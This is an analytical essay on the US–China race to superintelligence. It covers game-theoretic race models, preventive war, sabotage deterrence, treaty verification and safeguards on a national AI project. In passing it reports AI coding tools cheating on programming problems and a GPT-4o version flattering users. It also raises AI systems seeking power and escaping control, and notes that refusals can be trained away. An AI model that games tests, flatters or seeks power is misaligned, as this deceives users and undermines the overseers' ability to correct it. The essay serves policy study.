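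### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

To avoid a race in a prisoner's dilemma, a state needs to change its rival's interests, because the rival would race whatever it expected the state to do, but in a trust dilemma the state needs to change only the rival's expectations.

Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. They expect a race to risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy, so they think even the winner would do worse than if nobody had raced. These are their payoffs, with the American one first:

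| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hold back, neither gains by racing alone, since its payoff would fall from 10 to 2. If both race, neither gains by stopping alone, since its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Game theorists call such pairs of choices Nash equilibria. A prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both race.

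Most payoff tables put the row player's payoff first, but Katzke and Futerman's printed table describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's comes first. Read in the usual way, it gives 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races and 0 to the racer, so restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. Their text makes clear that they mean the game shown here.

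A state can rarely be sure what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*

which means when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

The type of game depends only on the order of the payoffs, but the 11 per cent threshold also depends on their sizes. Katzke and Futerman say that a state at the total mercy of an adversary is in the worst possible situation. Yet in their table, holding back alone (0) is only slightly worse than a mutual race (1). If holding back alone were worth −100, restraint would be the better choice only when *p* was above 93 per cent. The low threshold makes sense if a mutual race is nearly as bad as defeat, which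 they believe. A government that expected to come through a race intact would need far more trust in its rival before it held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar position by adjusting the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing. In that game, the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

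But with those numbers, racing still never does worse than restraint. Against a rival that holds back, both choices are worth 3, and against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and restraint nothing. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, and their case depends on those benefits. If cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 50 per cent.

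### Whether the prize survives the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), leaves open which game the two countries are playing. In its model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The winner receives *A*, and the other country receives *B*, the benefit of using AGI that someone else developed. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

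A country that accelerates while its rival does not changes its own expected payoff by

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, whose payoffs have the same order as those in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. In either game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same. Both countries will incur *c* anyway, so accelerating does not add to it and improves the country's chance of winning.

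Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.2 × 80, or 16, before the cost. When *c* is 10, each country will accelerate whatever the other does. When *c* is 25, each will hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which here is 16/25, or 64 per cent. For this threshold to be as low as Katzke and Futerman's 11 per cent, the cost would have to be nine times the gain from accelerating.

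The two models differ on whether the winner can enjoy the prize. In RAND's model, the winner collects *A* in full and *c* is subtracted separately, so *A* can be enormous while *c* stays small. Anyone who accepts premise 1, that the first builder gains a decisive advantage, will probably choose a huge *A* and find a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers grow with the prize, so they rate racing alone at only 2 and mutual restraint at 10. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that costs and rewards might be linked in this way, and that this could change what the countries do.

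If *c* is always some fraction of *A* − *B*, the size of the prize no longer matters. With *x* at 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if that fraction is below a fifth. If it is half or more, racing can never be the best reply to restraint. The dispute is then about what share of the prize a race would probably destroy, and supporters of racing can't settle it by arguing that the stakes are high.

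Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. A country that cheats may gain an advantage, but its rival can then respond by accelerating permanently. This threat deters cheating best when AGI is far away. With a 5 per cent chance of AGI each year, the countries can expect 19 years of the ordinary benefits of restraint before it arrives, compared with one year if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems close, which is also when a race would be most dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

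In RAND's main model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, but real governments may not. If Washington feared losing control of AI and Beijing thought the fear was unfounded, Washington could be in a trust dilemma while Beijing had strong reason to race.

### Racing to the Precipice

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, name three risks of an AI race: a state could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They consider the risk of losing control the newest and potentially the worst. But people who want to race also tend to overlook the risk of losing. At most one state can win, and if China is not yet racing, the United States could provoke a race that it might have avoided and could lose.

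*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can lead to a loss of control even when nobody wants one. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

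The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When *μ* is 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team fears another's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

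Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of another team is worth *se*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n* and

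*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team is completely safe. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

If each team knows only its own capability, *k*, it chooses

*s* = *k*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the greatest risks, so disaster is most likely when even the best team is weak. Writing *a* for *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*a*) when *μ* is below *a*, and *aⁿ*/((*n* + 1)*μⁿ*) when it is not.

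If everybody's capability is public, only the gap between the best team and the next, *Δ*, matters. The leader chooses

*s* = *Δ*/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *μ* is below *e*. When *μ* is larger, one must add (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μⁿ*).

With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

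| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity (*e*) always makes disaster more likely. This bears on premise 3, that an adversary's dominance would be much worse than one's own. An official who persuades the public that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction raises *e*, and the model predicts that American developers will then take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider values of *e* above 1, which would describe a team that preferred disaster to a rival's success.

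More teams usually make disaster more likely too, because each team has less chance of winning if it is careful. But more teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely.

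Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, disaster is least likely when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a leader that learns a rival is close behind has reason to cut its precautions. When enmity between teams is lower, though, it can be safer for all of them to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

One formula supports the case for racing. It implies that when capabilities are public, a leader far enough ahead takes every precaution, which fits Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it to improve safety. But the lead it needs grows with enmity (*e*). A lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety when *e* is 0.5, but leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster when *e* is 1.

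The model is most useful for showing which changes make cautious people take more risks. Its percentages are not forecasts. In the model, every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, whereas some precautions might barely slow a real developer, or might even improve its product. The teams all feel the same enmity, and they can't attack each other, steal each other's work or agree to slow down. No government regulates them. Abraham and colleagues also object that the model does not explain why teams invest in AI.

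### Safety cuts so far

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, argues in the RAND collection that AI companies were already cutting corners in 2025. They gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Like the teams in Armstrong's race, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might relax their safeguards if a competitor did, and each had written this into its safety policy.

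Brundage argues that if testing had become shorter only because the companies had become better at it, they would have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and AI coding tools from several companies cheated on programming problems. His evidence is about companies competing for customers, so it doesn't prove that governments would behave the same way. A government doesn't need to launch a product before Christmas, but it has less to fear from regulators and lawsuits.

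Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why speed itself could make AI less safe. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests of when a developer should stop, which are of little use to one that can't risk stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the reply that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them, and may get help from those systems. But even if AI systems became very good at research, legislatures would still need time to debate, and rival governments would still need time to negotiate.

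Katzke and Futerman connect this danger to premise 1. To defeat every rival, a superintelligence would have to be stronger than all the other armies and AI systems of its time combined. It would probably get that far ahead only if AI were improving extremely fast, which would leave its builders very little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked.

### When a rival might attack

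A race could also end in war before anyone finished. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project would face a dilemma over espionage. If Chinese spies could get in, they would steal enough for China to keep up, and the United States would lose its lead. If the tight security that supporters of a national project want kept them out, China might see no way to avoid defeat except to attack. That security would also put the work in a few guarded places, which an enemy could destroy more easily than laboratories scattered across the country.

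Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid both dangers. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The project might stay secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

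Katzke and Futerman leave out another possibility, that China would understand the danger and expect to lose the race, but still think an attack was worse. Governments have made such choices before. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but decided against it. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted that they might attack, but also held back. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a few Chinese bombs threatened American independence far less than a superintelligence would threaten China's.

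They also suggest that an attacker might hope to keep the war small by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. An attack that seems less likely to bring nuclear retaliation is more tempting, even if the attacker has misjudged the risk.

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that an American project would end in the domination of China. Attacking would cut this to 30 per cent but carry a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear war, which they consider equally bad. The chance of catastrophe if they attack is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37 per cent, so attacking looks better than waiting. If they instead put the chance of domination at 5 per cent, and an attack with the same risk of war would cut it to 3 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is about 13 per cent if they attack and 5 per cent if they wait, so they should leave the project alone. Whether attacking looks better can therefore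 depend on what the officials believe about the project, even if the project itself is the same.

RAND's research on preventive attack, an attack to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, also gives great weight to what people believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make such attacks more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI, which discusses the research under its later title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that convincing officials that AI will transform the world may help them prepare for it, but may also persuade them that they can't let a rival build it.

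Similarly, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that a state may attack because it fears a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. American rhetoric could therefore be dangerous in itself. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and his hope for an "eternal 1991". Officials in Beijing are unlikely to want another 1991, the year of the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, though American readers may take the phrase as a promise of lasting peace.

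Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war today, because most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the other side's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think that a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a race could also make a war over the island and its chip factories more likely.

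War could also come without anyone deciding to prevent a rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could assess the same AI systems differently and both enter a crisis expecting to win. One side's networks might already be compromised without its knowledge. If both governments feared a sudden attack, they might leave more decisions to machines so they could respond in time. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and a state falling behind in AI might want something similar.

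### Threatening to sabotage the winner

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed in 2025 to use the fear of attack to prevent a race. They call the plan mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under it, no state would try to build a superintelligence capable of dominating the others, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. Spies might first corrupt the work in secret. If that failed, the rivals could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

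Hendrycks and his co-authors have good reason to want an alternative to racing. They warn that officials who see defeat as unbearable might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI. If several governments each took that gamble, the total risk would be much higher.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. A nuclear power threatening retaliation has to act only if it is attacked, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. But under MAIM, a state has to act while its rival is still developing its AI, and has to decide from intelligence reports when the rival has gone too far.

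A RAND analyst makes several such objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The analyst does not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat might even lead a state to speed up in the hope of finishing before anyone could stop it.

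Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic but see other weaknesses. Bombing a data centre doesn't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, which could in time let a state train powerful AI without a very large data centre. MAIM could therefore slow progress for a while but not halt it. If developers learned to defend themselves against hackers and saboteurs, rivals would lose the milder threats that were supposed to come first and have only missiles left. Everyone would also have to understand the arrangement, since a government that didn't believe its rivals would attack might go too far without realising it.

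Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that the plan would encourage each state to build AI that is good at watching, outwitting and disabling a powerful enemy. Such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves. But a slower pace would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. They can't say whether MAIM or an open race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war. They think deterrence deserves further study, especially as an emergency measure if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent.

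### Simulated races

Nobody has seen a race to superintelligence, so some researchers have asked people to act one out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes what facilitators learned from running 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising over four years. Participants play governments and AI companies. As the technology advances, they decide what to develop, which policies to adopt and how to treat their rivals, and the facilitators work out what happens.

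Katzke and Futerman report that the states that fell behind in these games regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that such a state would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its independence once its rival deployed the new AI. This matches the argument about preventive attack but is weak evidence for it. The sessions shared a set of rules, so they are not 43 independent tests. Players also know that nobody will die and that the game will soon end, which makes a desperate attack much easier to order. The games are better evidence that people can end up at war without anyone planning it.

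In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants face a crisis for American security and discuss it with a simulated national security adviser. The exercises may show a lot about what American officials would be advised to do, but they can't show how the Chinese government would react.

### The case for going faster

Kreps thinks that faster AI progress could make relations between great powers more stable. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities, intentions and limits, and that getting through it sooner would give them fewer chances to blunder into a war. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

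Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it to predict the economic effects of sanctions, the political effects of a blockade or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. Rivals could build their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and present the results. If their forecasts of a crisis were similar, each would be less likely to misread the other. She admits that AI can make mistakes and that officials might trust it too much, and she wants armed forces to learn about its failures before a crisis.

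Her argument depends on how much danger the extra speed would add. If the uncertain period would last ten years at the present pace, with a 3 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk of war would be about 26 per cent. If acceleration shortened the period to four years and raised the annual risk to 5 per cent, the total would fall to 19 per cent. If it raised the annual risk to 8 per cent, the total would rise to 28 per cent.

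In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many people now expect it much sooner. If they are right, acceleration can remove fewer dangerous years, and governments have less time to agree on how to use the forecasts.

Kreps also assumes that governments and companies could follow one another's progress, such as through published tests and estimates of computing power. A secret national project would hide much of that information. She recognises that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. Her case for speed therefore gives little support to a new Manhattan Project.

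Greater openness could make developers less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts its precautions when it can see a rival close behind. The same information could reassure a general who feared a surprise attack but alarm a laboratory director who had thought the lead was safe. Which effect mattered more would depend on how close the race was and how much each side feared the other's victory.

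## Other ways to answer the fear of a rival

Even a government with good reasons to fear a Chinese superintelligence can look for a better answer than a race. It could agree with China that neither will build one yet, or it could build one jointly with other countries. If it insists on building superintelligence alone, it could at least put limits on the project before starting.

### Restraint that both sides can check

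If superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, each country will hold back once it is confident enough that the other is too. Inspections could provide that confidence. The United States and China would agree not to train AI beyond some limit and to let each other check. As long as both complied, premise 2 would be false, because the adversary would not be racing.

Inspectors would mostly look at hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Few factories can make such chips, so sales records would show roughly how many each country has, apart from smuggled ones. The chips also need large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A data centre with 100,000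 of them would use about 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre could serve customers with an approved model during the day and train a forbidden one at night. Inspectors could ask for records of the work, or limit the fast connections that let thousands of chips train one model together. But the more the inspectors learned about a data centre, the more its owners would worry that they were spying.

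One solution is to ban only what outsiders can detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could mostly detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. An AI treaty could similarly limit only the largest training runs.

More efficient training would make such a treaty much weaker. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After four years it would need about 1,200 chips, using less than two megawatts, no more than a hospital might use. The treaty's limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to visit far more buildings, most of them harmless.

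A cheaper project might also finish before anyone noticed it. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a secret project that takes two years, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding it before it finishes. If the project takes six months and the monthly chance is 3 per cent, the overall chance is only 17 per cent.

Inspectors have missed secret programmes before. Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites. It learned only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War that the country had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a complex the inspectors visited. The agency later obtained wider powers in many countries.

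The strongest objection to verified restraint is therefore that governments may not want an agreement until AI frightens them more, and by then training may be cheap. An agreement would be easiest to check now, while training is expensive.

Some companies have tried restraint without an agreement. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Altman also slowed OpenAI's work, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the same time, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Officials in Beijing had little way to check how much either company had slowed down, so the announcements gave them only a weak reason to ask Chinese companies to do the same.

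### A halt

Barnett and Scher want to go much further than limiting the largest training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They propose that countries first build an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. At some point countries would use it to begin a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The Halt might last decades, until researchers had good reason to believe that they could continue without a catastrophe.

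The plan's Off Switch needs less agreement than its Halt. A government that thinks AI is safe today could still want an Off Switch in case it changes its mind. But a Halt has drawbacks from the first day, because people would have to wait for whatever medicines and other inventions more advanced AI would have produced.

A Halt would remove premise 2 for as long as everyone complied. It would also address the danger from AI itself, which winning the race would not remove. ABC News reported that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at 10 per cent. Anyone who shares that estimate would have a reason to stop even if China gave up AI.

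Barnett and Scher discuss an American national project at greater length than any other alternative, basing the scenario on the writing of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, control its own AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a seizure of power at home. If each of these seven tasks had a 90 per cent chance of success, assuming success at the others, the project would have slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Barnett and Scher consider the project unacceptably dangerous, but they also list research that would help it, including research on how to recognise that its strategy is too risky and change course.

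They rate the national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting tyranny, and low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other outsiders. They rate the Halt as medium-risk for lasting tyranny and low-risk for everything else. These ratings are their own judgements and seem to assume that countries keep to the Halt. They mention separately that a Halt would be difficult to bring about. A government that tried for one and failed could end up in a race anyway, after years of not preparing for it.

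The strongest objection is that somebody would have to enforce the moratorium for decades, against every country able to collect enough chips. The number of such countries would grow as training became cheaper. If a country refused to stop, the others would have to decide whether to punish it, and sanctions might not be enough. If they bombed its data centres, the policy would begin to resemble deterrence by sabotage, with the same danger of escalation. Supporters of a Halt can answer that bombing one defiant country is less dangerous than letting several race, but this is less convincing if that country has nuclear weapons.

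*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) proposes that the United States build "Tool AI" for industry, science, education, health care and defence instead of AGI. Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote it in response to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation. He calls an AGI race "a suicide race" because he thinks nobody knows how to control the result. This argument removes premise 1, since a system that nobody controls gives no country an advantage.

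Tool AI would be a good way to keep a general technological lead, but it does less to answer the fear of a rival's superintelligence. If Tegmark is right that AGI can't be controlled and China builds it anyway, Americans will die along with everyone else, however good their tools are. If he is wrong and China can control it, the tools may not be enough to resist it. Either way, the United States would still need a way to persuade China to stop.

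### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies build AGI together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would bar their developers from training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

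Each country's votes would depend on its share of the equity. The United States would get 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that had agreed not to train frontier models. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other governments and to companies, though companies could not vote.

The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. But some, including what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States would need at least five other founders to agree to these.

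The proposal mainly changes premise 3. A German who feared American dominance would have less to fear if Germany and its partners could block the most important decisions. Americans might be safer too, because a president who wanted to use the system against domestic opponents would probably need help from abroad. Forethought expects each member to demand checks on the others out of fear for its own independence. It also thinks very few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so several of them together are less likely to allow a dictatorship than one alone.

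The same arrangement would offer China much less. Forethought would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier, but it assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. Together the nine founders would hold 67 per cent of the equity, just over two-thirds, so they could pass any decision they agreed on, even if China bought every share on sale. If all China did was stop training frontier models, it would receive about 1 per cent of the equity for free.

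In return for stopping, China would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate Chinese sovereignty. If China continued, the members would exclude it from AI-related trade. China would have no obvious way to enforce the promise once it had given up its own programme.

The coalition might look to officials in Beijing like an American project with more money and more allies. Forethought counts a possible larger lead as an advantage because it could give the project time to pause, but acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The coalition would mostly add countries to the winning side. Chinese officials might still prefer it to a purely American project, because Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and New Zealand all trade heavily with China, and those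 four could block an attack if it counted as a major decision.

Forethought's model is Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 that built the first global network of communications satellites. America's share began at about 61 per cent and later fell well below half. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but China joined in 1977. This shows that the United States can share control of an important technology and that a rival may eventually join. But China risked little by joining, because telephone satellites could not be used to overthrow its government.

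A supporter of racing would object that a project with nine founders could be slower and would give spies more places to look. Forethought acknowledges both problems but still tentatively prefers an international project to a purely American one, while expecting many details of its design to be wrong. Another note, described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), warns that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. The draft treaty is therefore temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, though by then the United States might be much harder to bargain with.

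### A conference in the middle of the race

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has proposed an international convention that would begin only when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems an intelligence explosion would bring. The summary in Forethought's series calls the idea potentially feasible if countries could agree quickly enough, but leaves unclear whether enforcement would work.

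A government could sign up to the proposal now even if it doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming, because it would expect never to have to attend the convention. If the explosion did begin, the convention might weaken premise 2 by giving China a reason to negotiate before racing or attacking.

The leader would lose little by pausing at the present rate of progress. If the rival kept working through the month, a six-month lead would shrink to five months, and on METR's figures the leader's advantage in task length would fall from a factor of 3.2 to 2.6. But if capability were doubling every month, the same pause would cut the advantage from a factor of 64 to 32. A supporter of racing could accept the first loss much more easily than the second, but the thresholds might not be crossed until progress was that fast.

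A month is also very little time. Delegates in San Francisco took two months to finish the United Nations Charter in 1945, even though the great powers had agreed on much of it the year before. AI might help draft the treaties, but ministers would still have to decide what their countries could accept. Governments could prepare by writing them in advance and leaving only a few questions for the conference.

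The thresholds may cause the most trouble. A system's developers would probably be the first to know that it had crossed one, and they might lose a fortune by admitting it. China would have to take the American government's word that the pause was real, unless inspectors were already in place. The convention would therefore work best as a later step, after inspectors had begun verifying restraint.

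In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* imagined a race between the United States and China, published another plan of this kind, "AI 2040: Plan A."

### A national project with limits

A country could also build superintelligence alone but restrict what anybody could do with it. This approach keeps all four premises and is meant to strengthen premise 3, because American dominance would be less dangerous if no president or director could use the system to take power. The project could answer to Congress, divide control of the weights, give many people access to its systems, and train the AI to refuse unlawful orders.

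Forethought's international design shows how divided control might work. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Each founder's leaders could also shut down the project's data centres. A purely American project could divide the weights between the president, Congress and a court, or let a few allies hold some of the parts.

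Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than one in use. The chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy the weights or disconnect the switch. Half of the international project's computing power would be in the United States. If the founders follow the rule literally, six of America's eight partners could decrypt the model without American consent, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

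The atomic bomb is a discouraging example. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain gave its consent before Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the agreement when they voted for the Act. Leading senators who oversaw the programme were appalled to learn of the British veto in 1947 and insisted on ending it. Britain, which needed American help and had no bomb of its own, gave up the veto in January 1948, less than five years after the agreement.

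Before training an AI to refuse unlawful orders, the project would have to decide whose interpretation of the law the AI should follow. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that interrogation methods widely regarded as torture were legal, and the department withdrew its main opinion two years later. An AI that accepted the government's legal advice would have helped with those interrogations, but if it trusted only its own reading of the law, it might refuse lawful orders too.

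Refusals are also only as secure as the model's weights, because anyone who can retrain a model can usually remove its refusals with far less work than it took to build. A project would therefore need to divide control of the weights and have outsiders check that nobody had trained the model to make an exception for the president.

Congress could do some of that checking by funding the project a year at a time and sending its own experts to inspect the systems. But overseers often depend on the organisation they oversee. Senate staff investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners had to read the agency's documents on computers it provided. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched those computers. A committee investigating a superintelligence might likewise have to rely on the project for an AI capable of understanding the system.

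Wide access would reduce this dependence. If Congress, the courts, newspapers and rival companies could all use systems nearly as good as the project's own, its leaders would find it much harder to deceive or overpower them. This safeguard conflicts most directly with racing, since Chinese developers could train their own models on the outputs of a model that millions of people use. A project could release its defensive tools widely and keep its weapons designs secret, but an AI that is good at finding flaws in American software for engineers to repair could also help attackers find them.

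All of these limits could fail after the project became powerful. They are most likely to last if people outside the project keep some power to check it, such as working shutdown switches or equally capable AI. With only a written promise, they would have no means of stopping a government that had decided to break it. The Quebec Agreement had no technical safeguards, so the British example doesn't show that a well-designed switch would fail.

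Some safeguards would hardly slow the project. Engineers could build the switches along with the data centres, and lawyers could write the rules while the first models were training. Repeated approvals would delay it more. If the project needed five approvals a year and stopped work for two weeks each time, it would lose ten weeks a year, more than a third of a six-month lead. It could lose much less by continuing other work during the reviews.

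Whether this is too much depends on why a person supports racing. Someone who merely prefers dominating to being dominated has little reason to give up any of the lead for safeguards at home, but a person who wants America to win because it is a democracy should be willing to give up some of it to keep the country democratic. If the lead is too short for that, the moral case for the project is much weaker.

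### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

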